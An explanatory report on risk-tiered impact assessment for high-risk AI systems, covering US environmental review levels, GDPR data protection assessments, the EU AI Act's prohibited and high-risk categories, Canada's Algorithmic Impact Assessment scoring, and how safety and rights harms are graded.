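# Risk-tiered impact assessment for high-risk AI systems with safety and rights harms

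## What an impact assessment is and why its depth varies

An impact assessment of an AI system is a documented study of whom the system could harm or benefit, how much, and how likely that is. An organisation conducts one to inform a decision about the system's use. Other fields required such studies first. US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their projects since 1970, and organisations in the European Union have had to assess their riskier uses of personal data since 2018. In both fields, greater potential harm calls for more study. The EU and Canada apply the same idea to AI by sorting systems into tiers, and all systems in a tier must meet the same assessment and control requirements. Of the systems the EU's AI Act permits, those with the heaviest duties are called "high-risk AI systems".

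### What goes into one

The international standard for impact assessment is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which is voluntary guidance. An organisation that follows it first describes the system, including its purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, and the places and languages in which people will use it. The organisation next identifies the people the system affects. It then assesses benefits and harms, including harms from failure and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and sets out measures for dealing with them.

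The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own version, the data protection impact assessment. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) list its minimum content: a description of what the organisation will do with the data and why, a judgement on whether this is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people's rights, and the measures against those risks. The judgement on necessity distinguishes it from most engineering studies, because it can lead to the conclusion that the organisation should not go ahead.

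The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which took over from the Working Party, released a standard form for consultation in 2026. The accompanying guide, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), distinguishes harms that come from malfunction, accident or attack from risks "that exist even if everything works exactly as designed". For example, a city that tracks every phone in its shopping streets intrudes on privacy even if its software has no bugs, and an assessor who looks only for failures will miss that. On the form, EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), the organisation rates the initial risk, adds safeguards, rates the remaining risk and records a decision. A responsible official has to approve the whole assessment.

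### The terms

A safety harm is death, injury or damage to health, including harm from failed equipment or infrastructure. For example, an infusion pump causes a safety harm if its software delivers ten times the right dose. A rights harm is interference with a legally protected right, such as equal treatment, privacy, due process or access to a public service. A benefits agency's fraud model causes a rights harm if it stops payments to people because they have foreign names, even if nobody falls ill.

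Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of its likelihood. A death is more severe than a bruise, even if bruises are more common. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated unit, such as one decision, one flight hour or one year of use. The choice of unit affects how large the likelihood looks. With an error rate of one in 10,000 decisions, an agency that uses the system for 50,000 decisions a year should expect about five errors a year. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*) but gives no formula for combining them.

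Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. If a pharmacist catches nine out of ten of the pump's wrong doses, the residual risk comes from the one that is missed. Under the GDPR, an organisation that finds a high residual risk must consult the data protection authority.

EU law also divides responsibility between providers and deployers. In the text of the AI Act that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a bank a program for screening job applications, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The firm knows how it built the program, while the bank knows who applies. The Article 29 Working Party described the same split for smart electricity meters, where a manufacturer can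 write an assessment and share it with utility companies, but each utility must still do its own for the way it uses the meters.

### Two neighbouring activities

Impact assessment overlaps with risk management, and people often confuse the two. In risk management, an organisation continuously identifies, estimates, treats and reviews hazards. An impact assessment is a document tied to a decision, and it focuses on the effects on other people. A company managing its own risks may reasonably worry about lawsuits and lost sales, and may insure against both. The Article 29 Working Party ruled out insurance as a way to treat risks to people's rights, since a payout to the company does not help the person whose medical file has leaked. ISO (2025) presents its impact assessment standard, which focuses on human and societal effects, as a complement to its AI risk management standard.

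The distinction between impact assessment and risk management is less sharp in practice than on paper. The final draft of ISO/IEC's impact assessment standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), advises organisations to consider a new assessment when a system's use, data, performance or surroundings change, and to do it before making the change. An organisation that follows this advice for a system it updates every month is doing something close to risk management.

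Conformity assessment is easier to distinguish from impact assessment. The maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. A face-recognition door lock might meet every requirement, but if a landlord then makes it the only way into a building, tenants whom it recognises badly would be locked out of their homes. The certificate would not show this.

### Where the tiers came from

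The US National Environmental Policy Act, the oldest of these schemes, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to build, fund or permit. The U.S. Code provides for three levels of review.

| Level | When an agency uses it | Page limit | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categorical exclusion | The action is of a kind that normally has no significant effect | No assessment or statement needed | None in the statute |
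| Environmental assessment | The agency foresees no significant effect, or does not know | 75 pages | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency reasonably foresees a significant effect | 150 pages, or 300 in extraordinarily complex cases | 2 years |

The exclusions cover minor actions, such as nesting platforms for wild birds and snow fences, two examples in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that agencies have mostly drawn up their exclusions by reviewing similar past actions and identifying the kinds that consistently did no significant damage. If "extraordinary circumstances" make a normally harmless action more dangerous at a particular site, the agency may have to give it a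 fuller review. The middle level of review ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to write the full statement, for which the agency must also invite public comment. CEQ, the White House council that oversees these reviews, removed its government-wide regulations with a final rule in January 2026, but the levels of review remain because Congress wrote them into the statute in 2023.

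Data protection law is simpler. An organisation must do a full assessment only where its use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The GDPR gives three examples: extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The Article 29 Working Party added nine criteria for less clear cases, including data about vulnerable people and the use of new technology. Below the threshold, the organisation must still manage its risks but does not have to write the assessment. National authorities keep their own lists of which uses require an assessment and which do not. A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would replace these lists with a single one, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA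 template*.

### Why have tiers at all?

The most obvious reason to vary the depth of assessments is to save money and expert time. The US Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million for each full impact statement between 2003 and 2012, according to figures GAO collected. The department carried out 9,060 reviews of all levels in the five fiscal years to 2012. If each had been a full statement at that price, the contractors' bill would have been about $12.7 billion. That estimate is too high, since a statement on a snow fence would surely cost less than one on a nuclear waste site, but even a tenth of it would be a poor use of an environmental budget.

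Assessments are also a heavier burden for small organizations. Much of the work is the same whoever does it, so a requirement that a multinational hardly notices could keep a rural clinic from using a harmless scheduling tool. Reviewers who must read everything will read most of it badly. If tiers work, reviewers give their closest attention to the cases where people could die or lose their livelihoods.

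The general argument for tiers is good, but there is little measurement to support it. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examined about 32,000 US reviews of energy projects and found that 91% were categorical exclusions. Among solar projects, those with more generating capacity were more likely to get a deeper review. This is evidence that agencies reserve deeper reviews for larger projects, but larger projects are not necessarily more harmful. Zapatka and Landau also caution that a high share of exclusions is not in itself a success. GAO found that agencies did not routinely track what the reviews cost and that information on their benefits was largely qualitative, so no one can compare the savings from tiers with the harm prevented.

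### Judging the harm before the study

Every tiered scheme is somewhat circular, because the tier depends on how much harm a system could do, and the assessment is how people find that out. Someone therefore has to estimate the potential harm before the assessment, with less information, to choose the tier.

Environmental agencies can partly rely on experience to decide how deep a review should go. They have built many snow fences, for example, and know their effects. A hospital or benefits office buying a new kind of AI system often has no such record, and a record from last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. It therefore needs a sensible default for when the effects are unknown. US agencies must do at least the middle level of review when the significance of an effect "is unknown", unless an exclusion applies. The Article 29 Working Party recommended doing the assessment whenever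 it is unclear whether the law requires one. ISO/IEC suggest first doing a brief version of the assessment, only to determine whether the full one is necessary.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, thinks this gets the order wrong. ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights*, written while the European Commission was preparing its AI legislation, argues for assessing the human rights impact of every AI system first and setting the tier afterwards. A regulator or independent expert would run the assessment and rate a risk higher when uncertainty made it hard to measure. ECNL objects that limiting safeguards to high-risk systems would leave every other system in a legal vacuum and put the burden of proof on the people subjected to a system instead of on its developers or deployers. It also worries that if serious duties attach only to high-risk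 systems, developers have a reason to call their systems low-risk.

The worry is fair, and penalties only partly address it. Under the GDPR, an authority can fine an organisation up to €10 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for skipping a required assessment, but only if it notices the omission. But under ECNL's remedy, assessing every system thoroughly would give up most of the saving that tiers exist to provide. A first assessment short enough to be practical for every system would be a screening exercise much like the one in the ISO/IEC draft, except that someone independent would do it, which may well be the most valuable part of the proposal.

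Legislators can also set a tier for reasons that have little to do with harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress writes an exclusion into law, nobody has to show that the excluded actions are normally harmless. Some of these exclusions are meant to speed up projects that Congress favours.

### Depth and content

As a system moves up a tier, its assessment can change in depth and in content. Depth means how much evidence the assessment needs, how independent the reviewer is, and how senior the person who signs it is. Content means which harms the assessors examine and by what method. The levels of US environmental review vary mainly in depth. According to EPA's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process*, a short assessment and a full statement both cover alternatives and environmental effects, and the full statement adds more detail and a formal exchange with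 the public. That design is reasonable when all the harms are of roughly one kind, but the harms from AI systems often are not. A developer can write hundreds of pages on whether a system injures people without checking which people it turns away.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. The company that supplies the tool is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. If the tool misses a heart attack and ranks the patient near the bottom, the patient may die waiting, which is a safety harm. If it misses heart attacks more often in women than in men, it also discriminates, which is a rights harm. If a quarter of heart attack patients are women, an overall miss rate of 2% could mean that the tool misses 1% of heart attacks in men and 5% in women. Testing it on ten times as many patients would make the 2% estimate more precise, but wouldn't reveal this gap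 unless someone calculated the rates for men and women separately.

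## How a system is assigned to a tier

Under the EU's AI Act, a company finds its system's tier by checking lists of practices, products and uses, whereas a Canadian federal department answers a questionnaire about its system and adds up the points. EU lawmakers therefore made most of the judgements about harm in advance, for whole classes of systems, while Canadian officials make them for each system.

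### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The main duty at the limited level is transparency, so that people know, for example, when they are talking to a chatbot. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a distinct level.

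A provider should start with Article 5, since there is no point in classifying a system that nobody may sell or use. By the Commission's count, Article 5 prohibits nine practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face-recognition databases
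- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

The EU added the prohibition on intimate images and child abuse material through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. An unofficial guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, counts ten prohibitions because it treats the two kinds of material separately. (The proposed Digital Omnibus that would change the rules on data protection assessments is a different law.)

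Assigning a system to a tier sometimes takes more than checking the list. Gasiola and colleagues point out that Article 5 prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Someone has to estimate the harm to know whether the prohibition applies. Exceptions can also change a system's tier. An employer may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, in which case the same technology is high-risk instead of prohibited, even though it may intrude on the employee just as much.

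The prohibition on intimate images depends less on a system's purpose than the rest of the Act does. A provider breaks it by supplying a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. An image generator sold for advertising work could therefore be unlawful because of what it can do, even if its provider never intended it to make such images.

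### AI in regulated products

Article 6 defines the high-risk tier, which a system can enter by two routes. One is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws that cover medical devices, machinery, aircraft and other goods. The system must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission gives the example of an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

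A system's tier can depend on whether it counts as a "safety component". EU lawmakers decided that the original Act's definition was unclear and could cover systems that posed little danger. Under the 2026 version, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that a product uses solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

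A surgical robot might have two extra programs. One predicts how long operations will last so that the hospital can plan its theatres. If it fails, some patients wait and some staff go home late, so it is probably not a safety component. The other sharpens the camera image for the surgeon's comfort. The provider might call this user assistance, but the program is a safety component because the patient could be hurt if the image froze during an operation. If the test didn't consider the effects of failure, a provider could lower a system's tier by understating its purpose.

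The amendment also narrowed the condition about outside assessment. For example, an outside assessment no longer counts if a product needs it only because of possible radio interference that does not affect health and safety. A high-risk classification does not by itself require a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official technical standards. Those manufacturers keep that option when they build in high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

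A high-risk AI system is not always directly subject to the Act's requirements. The European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, so the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law. Medical device makers wanted the same treatment but did not get it. An AI safety component in a factory press and one in a surgical robot are both high-risk, but their makers will find their duties in different laws.

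### Listed uses and the exemption

The other route is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk by this route, a system must match a listed use, not just operate in one of these areas. For example, the list covers a university's system for scoring exams but not its system for assigning lecture rooms.

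The hospital tool that ranks emergency patients is on the list too, under essential services. If the medical device rules also cover it, it is high-risk by both routes, and the provider follows the medical device procedure for its conformity assessment.

The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within the eight areas already listed there and the Commission shows that it poses a risk at least as great as the existing uses. Covering a harmful use outside those areas would require new legislation.

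Article 6(3) then lets some systems out. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act describes four kinds of system that can qualify:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned job applications into a standard format.
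- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a finished report.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, without replacing the person's judgement or influencing it without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing the documents in a case file.

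Despite the exemption, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, finances, health, behaviour or similar characteristics. For example, a program that ranks job applicants by predicted performance cannot use the exemption, even if a recruiter reads every ranking and can ignore it. Because many of the listed uses involve judging individuals, the exemption is probably unavailable for much of what providers would most like to exempt.

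The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, and it must register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act gives no general criteria for when a risk is significant and that the Commission has not presented a method of calculating risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses measurements or methods that put its system below the threshold. For example, a provider could test a screening tool on a convenient group of applicants, find very little risk, and document that finding thoroughly.

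According to Donawa's *MedTech Europe disappointed with EC conclusion on AI Act* (2026), a notice from a medical device consultancy, the Commission published draft classification guidelines in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. The draft has separate parts on general principles, Annex I and Annex III, and gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission says that the examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. The high-risk obligations do not apply until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

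### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's scheme covers the federal government's own decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an automated decision system. The directive applies to decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit, a permit or entry to the country.

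The Canadian directive covers systems that only help an official decide. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places in scope a system that summarises a client's information for the officer who will judge eligibility. In the EU, the provider of a similar system might argue that it does only preparatory work and is exempt. The Canadian approach seems safer here, because an officer who reads only the summary will not notice what the system left out. The directive does not cover simple rules that leave no room for judgement, such as checking that an applicant meets a regulation's minimum age of 18.

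The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions fall into six areas, and their points add up to the raw impact score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project: reasons for automation, people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13% |
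| System: capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain its results, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision: what kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, and how lasting they are | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data: personal information, security classification, quality | 16 | 55 | 33% |
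| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |

The mitigation score has a maximum of 77 points. Up to 10 are for consulting people inside and outside government, and up to 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. These measures include keeping an audit trail, giving people a way to challenge decisions, and removing identifying details from data.

To find the level, officials take four steps:

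1. They add up the points for risk.
2. They add up the points for mitigation and check whether these reach 80% of the maximum, which takes at least 62 of the 77 points.
3. If they do, officials deduct 15% from the raw impact score. If not, they deduct nothing. The result is the current score.
4. They express the current score as a percentage of 169 and read off the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

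A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and repeats it before the system goes into operation, to check that the answers describe the system it built. Carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower the level. To lower it, the department needs a new assessment with updated information.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to choose the option with the lowest score if they do not know the answer to a question. This is hard to defend, because a department that has not found out whether its system's effects are reversible gets a lower score than one that knows they are irreversible. US environmental agencies instead move up to the middle level of review when they do not know how significant an effect is. The second assessment should catch some of these gaps, since officials know more by then, but the first one guides how the department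 designs the system and whom it consults.

### What each level requires

The table gives the main requirements in the text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive from 2023.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | At least two qualified experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
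| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | People must be able to intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation of common results, published | An explanation to each person who is refused a benefit or service or faces regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
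| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In June 2025, Canada amended the directive and added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts to the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims of the amendments as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

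At every level, departments must test for unintended bias, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. Even Level I systems are therefore subject to rules, unlike most minimal-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

The requirements change most between Level II and Level III. Up to Level II, a machine can refuse someone a benefit without any official looking at the case, but from Level III a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system.

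### A system that scores 54%

Suppose a department builds a system to decide applications for a disability benefit, and its raw impact score is 54% of the maximum, or about 91 points. This score puts the system in Level III, so an official must make each final decision, the department must publish a description of the system, and the deputy head must approve it.

Now suppose the department has also planned its safeguards well and earns 62 points for mitigation. It can deduct 15% from the raw score:

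54% × (1 − 0.15) = 45.9%

The system is now at Level II. (If the deduction meant 15 percentage points, the result would be 39%, which is also Level II.) The department must still consult an expert, notify applicants and explain each refusal. But it no longer needs the deputy head's approval, and the system may refuse applications without an official's involvement.

With 61 points for mitigation, the department would have got no deduction and the system would have stayed at Level III. One point on a privacy or data quality question can therefore determine whether a human decides disability claims. The deduction can move a system below Level III at any raw score from 51% to almost 59%. At 60%, it lowers the score to exactly 51%, and the system stays at Level III.

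There is a reasonable case for a deduction, because it gives departments more reason to build in safeguards and because a well-protected system is probably less dangerous than a poorly protected one with the same raw score. But the deduction is the same 15% whether a department has prevented most wrongful refusals or has mainly secured its database, so its size doesn't reflect how much the safeguards reduce the risk. A department can even skip consultation and still get the deduction, because the other measures are worth up to 67 points and it needs only 62. On the European data protection form, an organisation records the risk before and after safeguards for a decision-maker to see. This is less convenient but shows more clearly what the safeguards achieve.

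### When one total adds up different harms

The questionnaire adds up points for harms to rights, health, finances and ecosystems, along with points for things that are not harms, such as the security classification of the data. A point counts the same toward the total whichever of these it is for.

Adding the points together can hide a severe harm, because it doesn't ensure that the worst harm determines the level. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and zero elsewhere would have 52 of 169 points, or 31%, and be at Level II, "moderate impact". The maximum for the type of decision would add 8 points and bring it to 36%, still Level II. Conversely, the other five areas have 117 points between them, so a system could reach 69% and Level III with no points for impact. Real systems will rarely approach either extreme, because a system that could do great harm usually also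 uses sensitive data and serves vulnerable clients.

Adding up the points also loses information that officials need when they choose safeguards. Suppose two systems each score 91 points. One flags visa applicants for extra scrutiny, and its points come mostly from effects on rights. The other decides how soon people get funding for medical equipment, and its points come mostly from effects on health. Both are at Level III, so both departments must provide notice, explanations and a human decision-maker. Those measures suit the visa system because an applicant who knows the reasons can challenge them. They do less for someone whose condition gets worse during a wrongly long wait. That person would benefit more if the department had tested the system against doctors' judgements of urgency. No requirement in the table becomes stricter specifically because a system could injure people.

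The department publishes its answers along with the score, so a careful reader can work out where the points came from. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps process claims lists a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the raw score put the system at Level I, with no peer review or notice.

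Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven such assessments by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. No published study seems to count the assessments at each level across the whole government. Such a count would be useful because if nearly every system were assigned to Level I or II, the thresholds would do little to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

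### Do lists misjudge the size of a risk?

Lists, unlike scores, keep different uses apart, but they treat every instance of a use alike. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argue that the AI Act will misjudge the size of risks for this reason, making its rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. The Act's categories depend mainly on a system's technology and broad area of use, so the impact seems settled before anyone looks at the actual circumstances. The paper is based on the draft Act of May 2023, but the final Act has the same basic design.

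One proposal would replace broad areas with specific scenarios, using a method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change developed for climate risk. An assessor would look at the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond to it. The assessor would also consider how these factors affect each other and how risks from other sources add to them. A proportionality test would then weigh the values that the system threatens against those that regulation would restrict, such as the freedom to run a business.

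A list of uses can put systems with different levels of risk in the same tier. A garden centre might use a program to rank 40 applicants for summer jobs, and the owner might interview most of them anyway. A recruitment platform might use the same program on two million people a year, many of whom are out of work, and send employers only the top ten for each post. The hazard is the same, but the platform exposes far more people to it, they have more to lose, and nobody is likely to notice a good applicant ranked eleventh. Both uses are on the Annex III list, and because both involve profiling, neither qualifies for the exemption.

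The argument for lists is that they are predictable and easy to apply. A start-up can read Annex III before it writes any code and know roughly what the law will require. Under the scenario method, its system's tier could depend on how many customers it attracts and who they are, which it cannot know yet. A regulator also needs much less time to check whether a system screens job applicants than to check an estimate of vulnerability. Lists leave less room for the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe, because a provider that wants a lower tier has fewer numbers to adjust. Novelli and colleagues themselves credit risk-based rules with setting clear priorities and distributing costs openly.

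This reply is convincing for the choice of tier, but the list need not determine everything a provider does afterwards. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, and the scenario method would fit there, as Novelli and colleagues also suggest. The garden centre and the recruitment platform would stay in the same tier, but a provider would do more work on the risks of the larger use. By then, the provider would also have data that nobody has when choosing a tier.

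This would not help with harmful systems that are missing from the list. Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that a listed system is less dangerous than it looks, but the Act gives the public no equivalent procedure for arguing that an unlisted system is more dangerous. Errors that burden companies are therefore easier to correct than errors that leave people unprotected. Canada's questionnaire is better in this respect because it applies to any system that helps make an administrative decision, including kinds that nobody had thought of when the government wrote the questions.

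### Assistants and agents without a single purpose

Both mechanisms depend on someone being able to say what a system is for. The EU's lists mostly refer to a system's intended purpose, which the provider determines, and Canadian officials answer questions about a particular decision. This is harder for general-purpose assistants. An office worker can use the same assistant to translate a menu, tidy a spreadsheet and rank job applicants, and only ranking applicants is on the EU's list. Almost every assistant would be high-risk if its tier depended on the most dangerous thing it could do, and almost none would be if it depended on the provider's description.

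The AI Act deals with changes in a system's use mainly by shifting responsibility to whoever makes the change. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up an ordinary AI assistant to rank applicants could thus become the provider of a high-risk system, with far more duties than a deployer, even if it has only a dozen staff and no access to the model's internals.

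The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give such a firm technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But none of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to write, and a cautious company has good reason to include it. The employer would then have the duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of models and systems used in high-risk AI to agree in writing on the information they will provide, but it is unclear how much of the missing information this would cover.

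Canada classifies each use of a system separately. Under the Government of Canada's guide, the directive covers a chatbot if officers use it to recommend a course of action, but not if it only directs people to government websites. Using an existing system to deliver a different service counts as a significant modification and requires a new assessment. Classifying by use is sensible because the department, unlike the company that trained the model, knows how its staff use the chatbot. But the approach works only if someone notices when the use changes, and an officer can start pasting case files into a chatbot meant for website questions without anything prompting a new assessment.

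Agents, which carry out a series of actions with tools such as email and databases, make such changes harder to notice. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to arrange next week's interviews and gives it access to the applicants' files. Finding free times in a calendar is a narrow procedural task. But if there are 30 applicants and only eight free slots, the agent may choose whom to invite, which means it is screening job applicants. The recruiter never intended this use, and no one would have thought to check the agent's tier at any point.

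A deployer could classify an agent by its permissions instead of its purpose. The recruiter's agent would be high-risk if it could both read applications and send invitations, but not if it could see only names and calendars. The deployer could then lower the tier by removing access, which also removes the danger. But this method would put many harmless office agents in the high-risk tier, because most of them need to read files and send messages to be useful.

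Lawmakers could also model a test for the high-risk tier on the EU's prohibition on intimate images. Under that rule, a general-purpose image generator is unlawful if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes the prohibited images and lacks adequate safeguards, regardless of its stated purpose. A similar test for the high-risk tier would require an agent's provider to consider whether the agent foreseeably screens applicants when people ask it to arrange interviews. This test would be harder to apply because a list of eight interviews looks the same whether the agent or the recruiter picked the names, while a nude image of a real person who did not consent is fairly easy to recognise.

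## How severity is measured and combined with likelihood

The lists and questionnaires used to sort AI systems into tiers depend on judgements about how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. Safety engineers and human rights practitioners both have established ways of grading severity, but they grade different things. Assessors can also combine severity with likelihood in several ways, and their choice can affect a system's tier.

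### Grading injuries

Makers of medical devices take most of their vocabulary from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the standard defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a trade guide, gives the standard's definition of severity as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard.

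Manufacturers define their own severity classes. A common scale has five:

- negligible: inconvenience or passing discomfort
- minor: a temporary injury that needs no medical treatment
- serious: an injury that needs treatment
- critical: permanent impairment or irreversible injury
- fatal: death

Severity labels are not much use alone, because one engineer may call a harm "serious" that another would call "minor". The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to define each class by specific features and to add examples for the particular device. In its illustration, the class just below death covers harm that requires intensive medical treatment, or irreversible harm above a stated percentage of disability.

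Even with good definitions, an engineer has to decide which harm to grade, because one fault usually causes a chain of them. For example, an infusion pump gives too much of an opioid, the patient's breathing slows, lack of oxygen damages the brain, and the patient dies. The engineer could grade the slowed breathing, which is treatable, or the death. An engineer who grades the death should also record that most patients whose breathing slows do not die. Otherwise, the assessment will combine the severity of death with the likelihood of slowed breathing.

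### Grading harm to rights

The usual criteria for the severity of harm to rights come from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which are not legally binding. The UN's guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains that a company harms a human right when it removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy it. The severity of the harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (the limits on restoring people to their earlier situation). Any one of these can make a harm severe.

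| | Injury scale | Human rights scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What assessors grade | Damage to a person's health | Loss of the ability to enjoy a right |
| Grades | Fixed classes, from negligible to fatal | No fixed classes; severity is relative to the organisation's other impacts |
| Number of people | Usually counted under likelihood | Part of severity |
| Permanence | Separates the upper classes from the lower | A criterion of its own |
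| Compensation | Does not change the class | Counts only as far as it restores people's situation |

The row on numbers causes the most trouble when one team uses both scales. In the Johner Institute's illustration, the top class is the death of "one or more patients", so one death and a hundred deaths get the same severity grade, and the difference has to appear under likelihood. On the UN scale, the number of people raises the severity itself. An assessor counts the same claimants twice if they rate a benefits system's harm as severe because it affects thousands of claimants, and then as likely because it happens thousands of times a year.

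The words are a trap too. "Scale" means gravity in the UN principles, but many people use it for the number of people affected.

Irremediability can also increase while an organisation waits to act. In an example from the United Nations, unfairly dismissed workers become harder to reinstate if their employer takes too long to put things right, because they may have moved away to find other work. An assessor therefore needs to ask how quickly the organisation would notice a mistake, as well as whether it could correct one.

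Providers often cannot answer that question. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) adapted the UN criteria to language models and tested five models on writing political news about a false claim made in a US presidential debate. The study measured how often and how badly the models went wrong, but left out remediability because it depends on who uses the model. A newspaper's editors may catch an error that a website with automatic publishing would miss.

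### Rights can be infringed without measurable damage

Interfering with a person's rights can be a harm even when it causes no injury, but the injury scale would record it as no harm. Suppose an employer secretly reads a worker's private messages for a year, finds nothing of interest and never mentions it. The worker has lost no money and suffered no distress, but the employer has clearly interfered with the worker's right to privacy.

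Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, argue that assessors who look only for damage will favour fields where damage is easy to count, mainly finance and medicine. Violations that cause no financial loss or harm to health then seem not to matter. Lawyers have traditionally avoided this problem by asking only whether someone has violated a right, but a yes-or-no answer does little to help an organisation rate severity.

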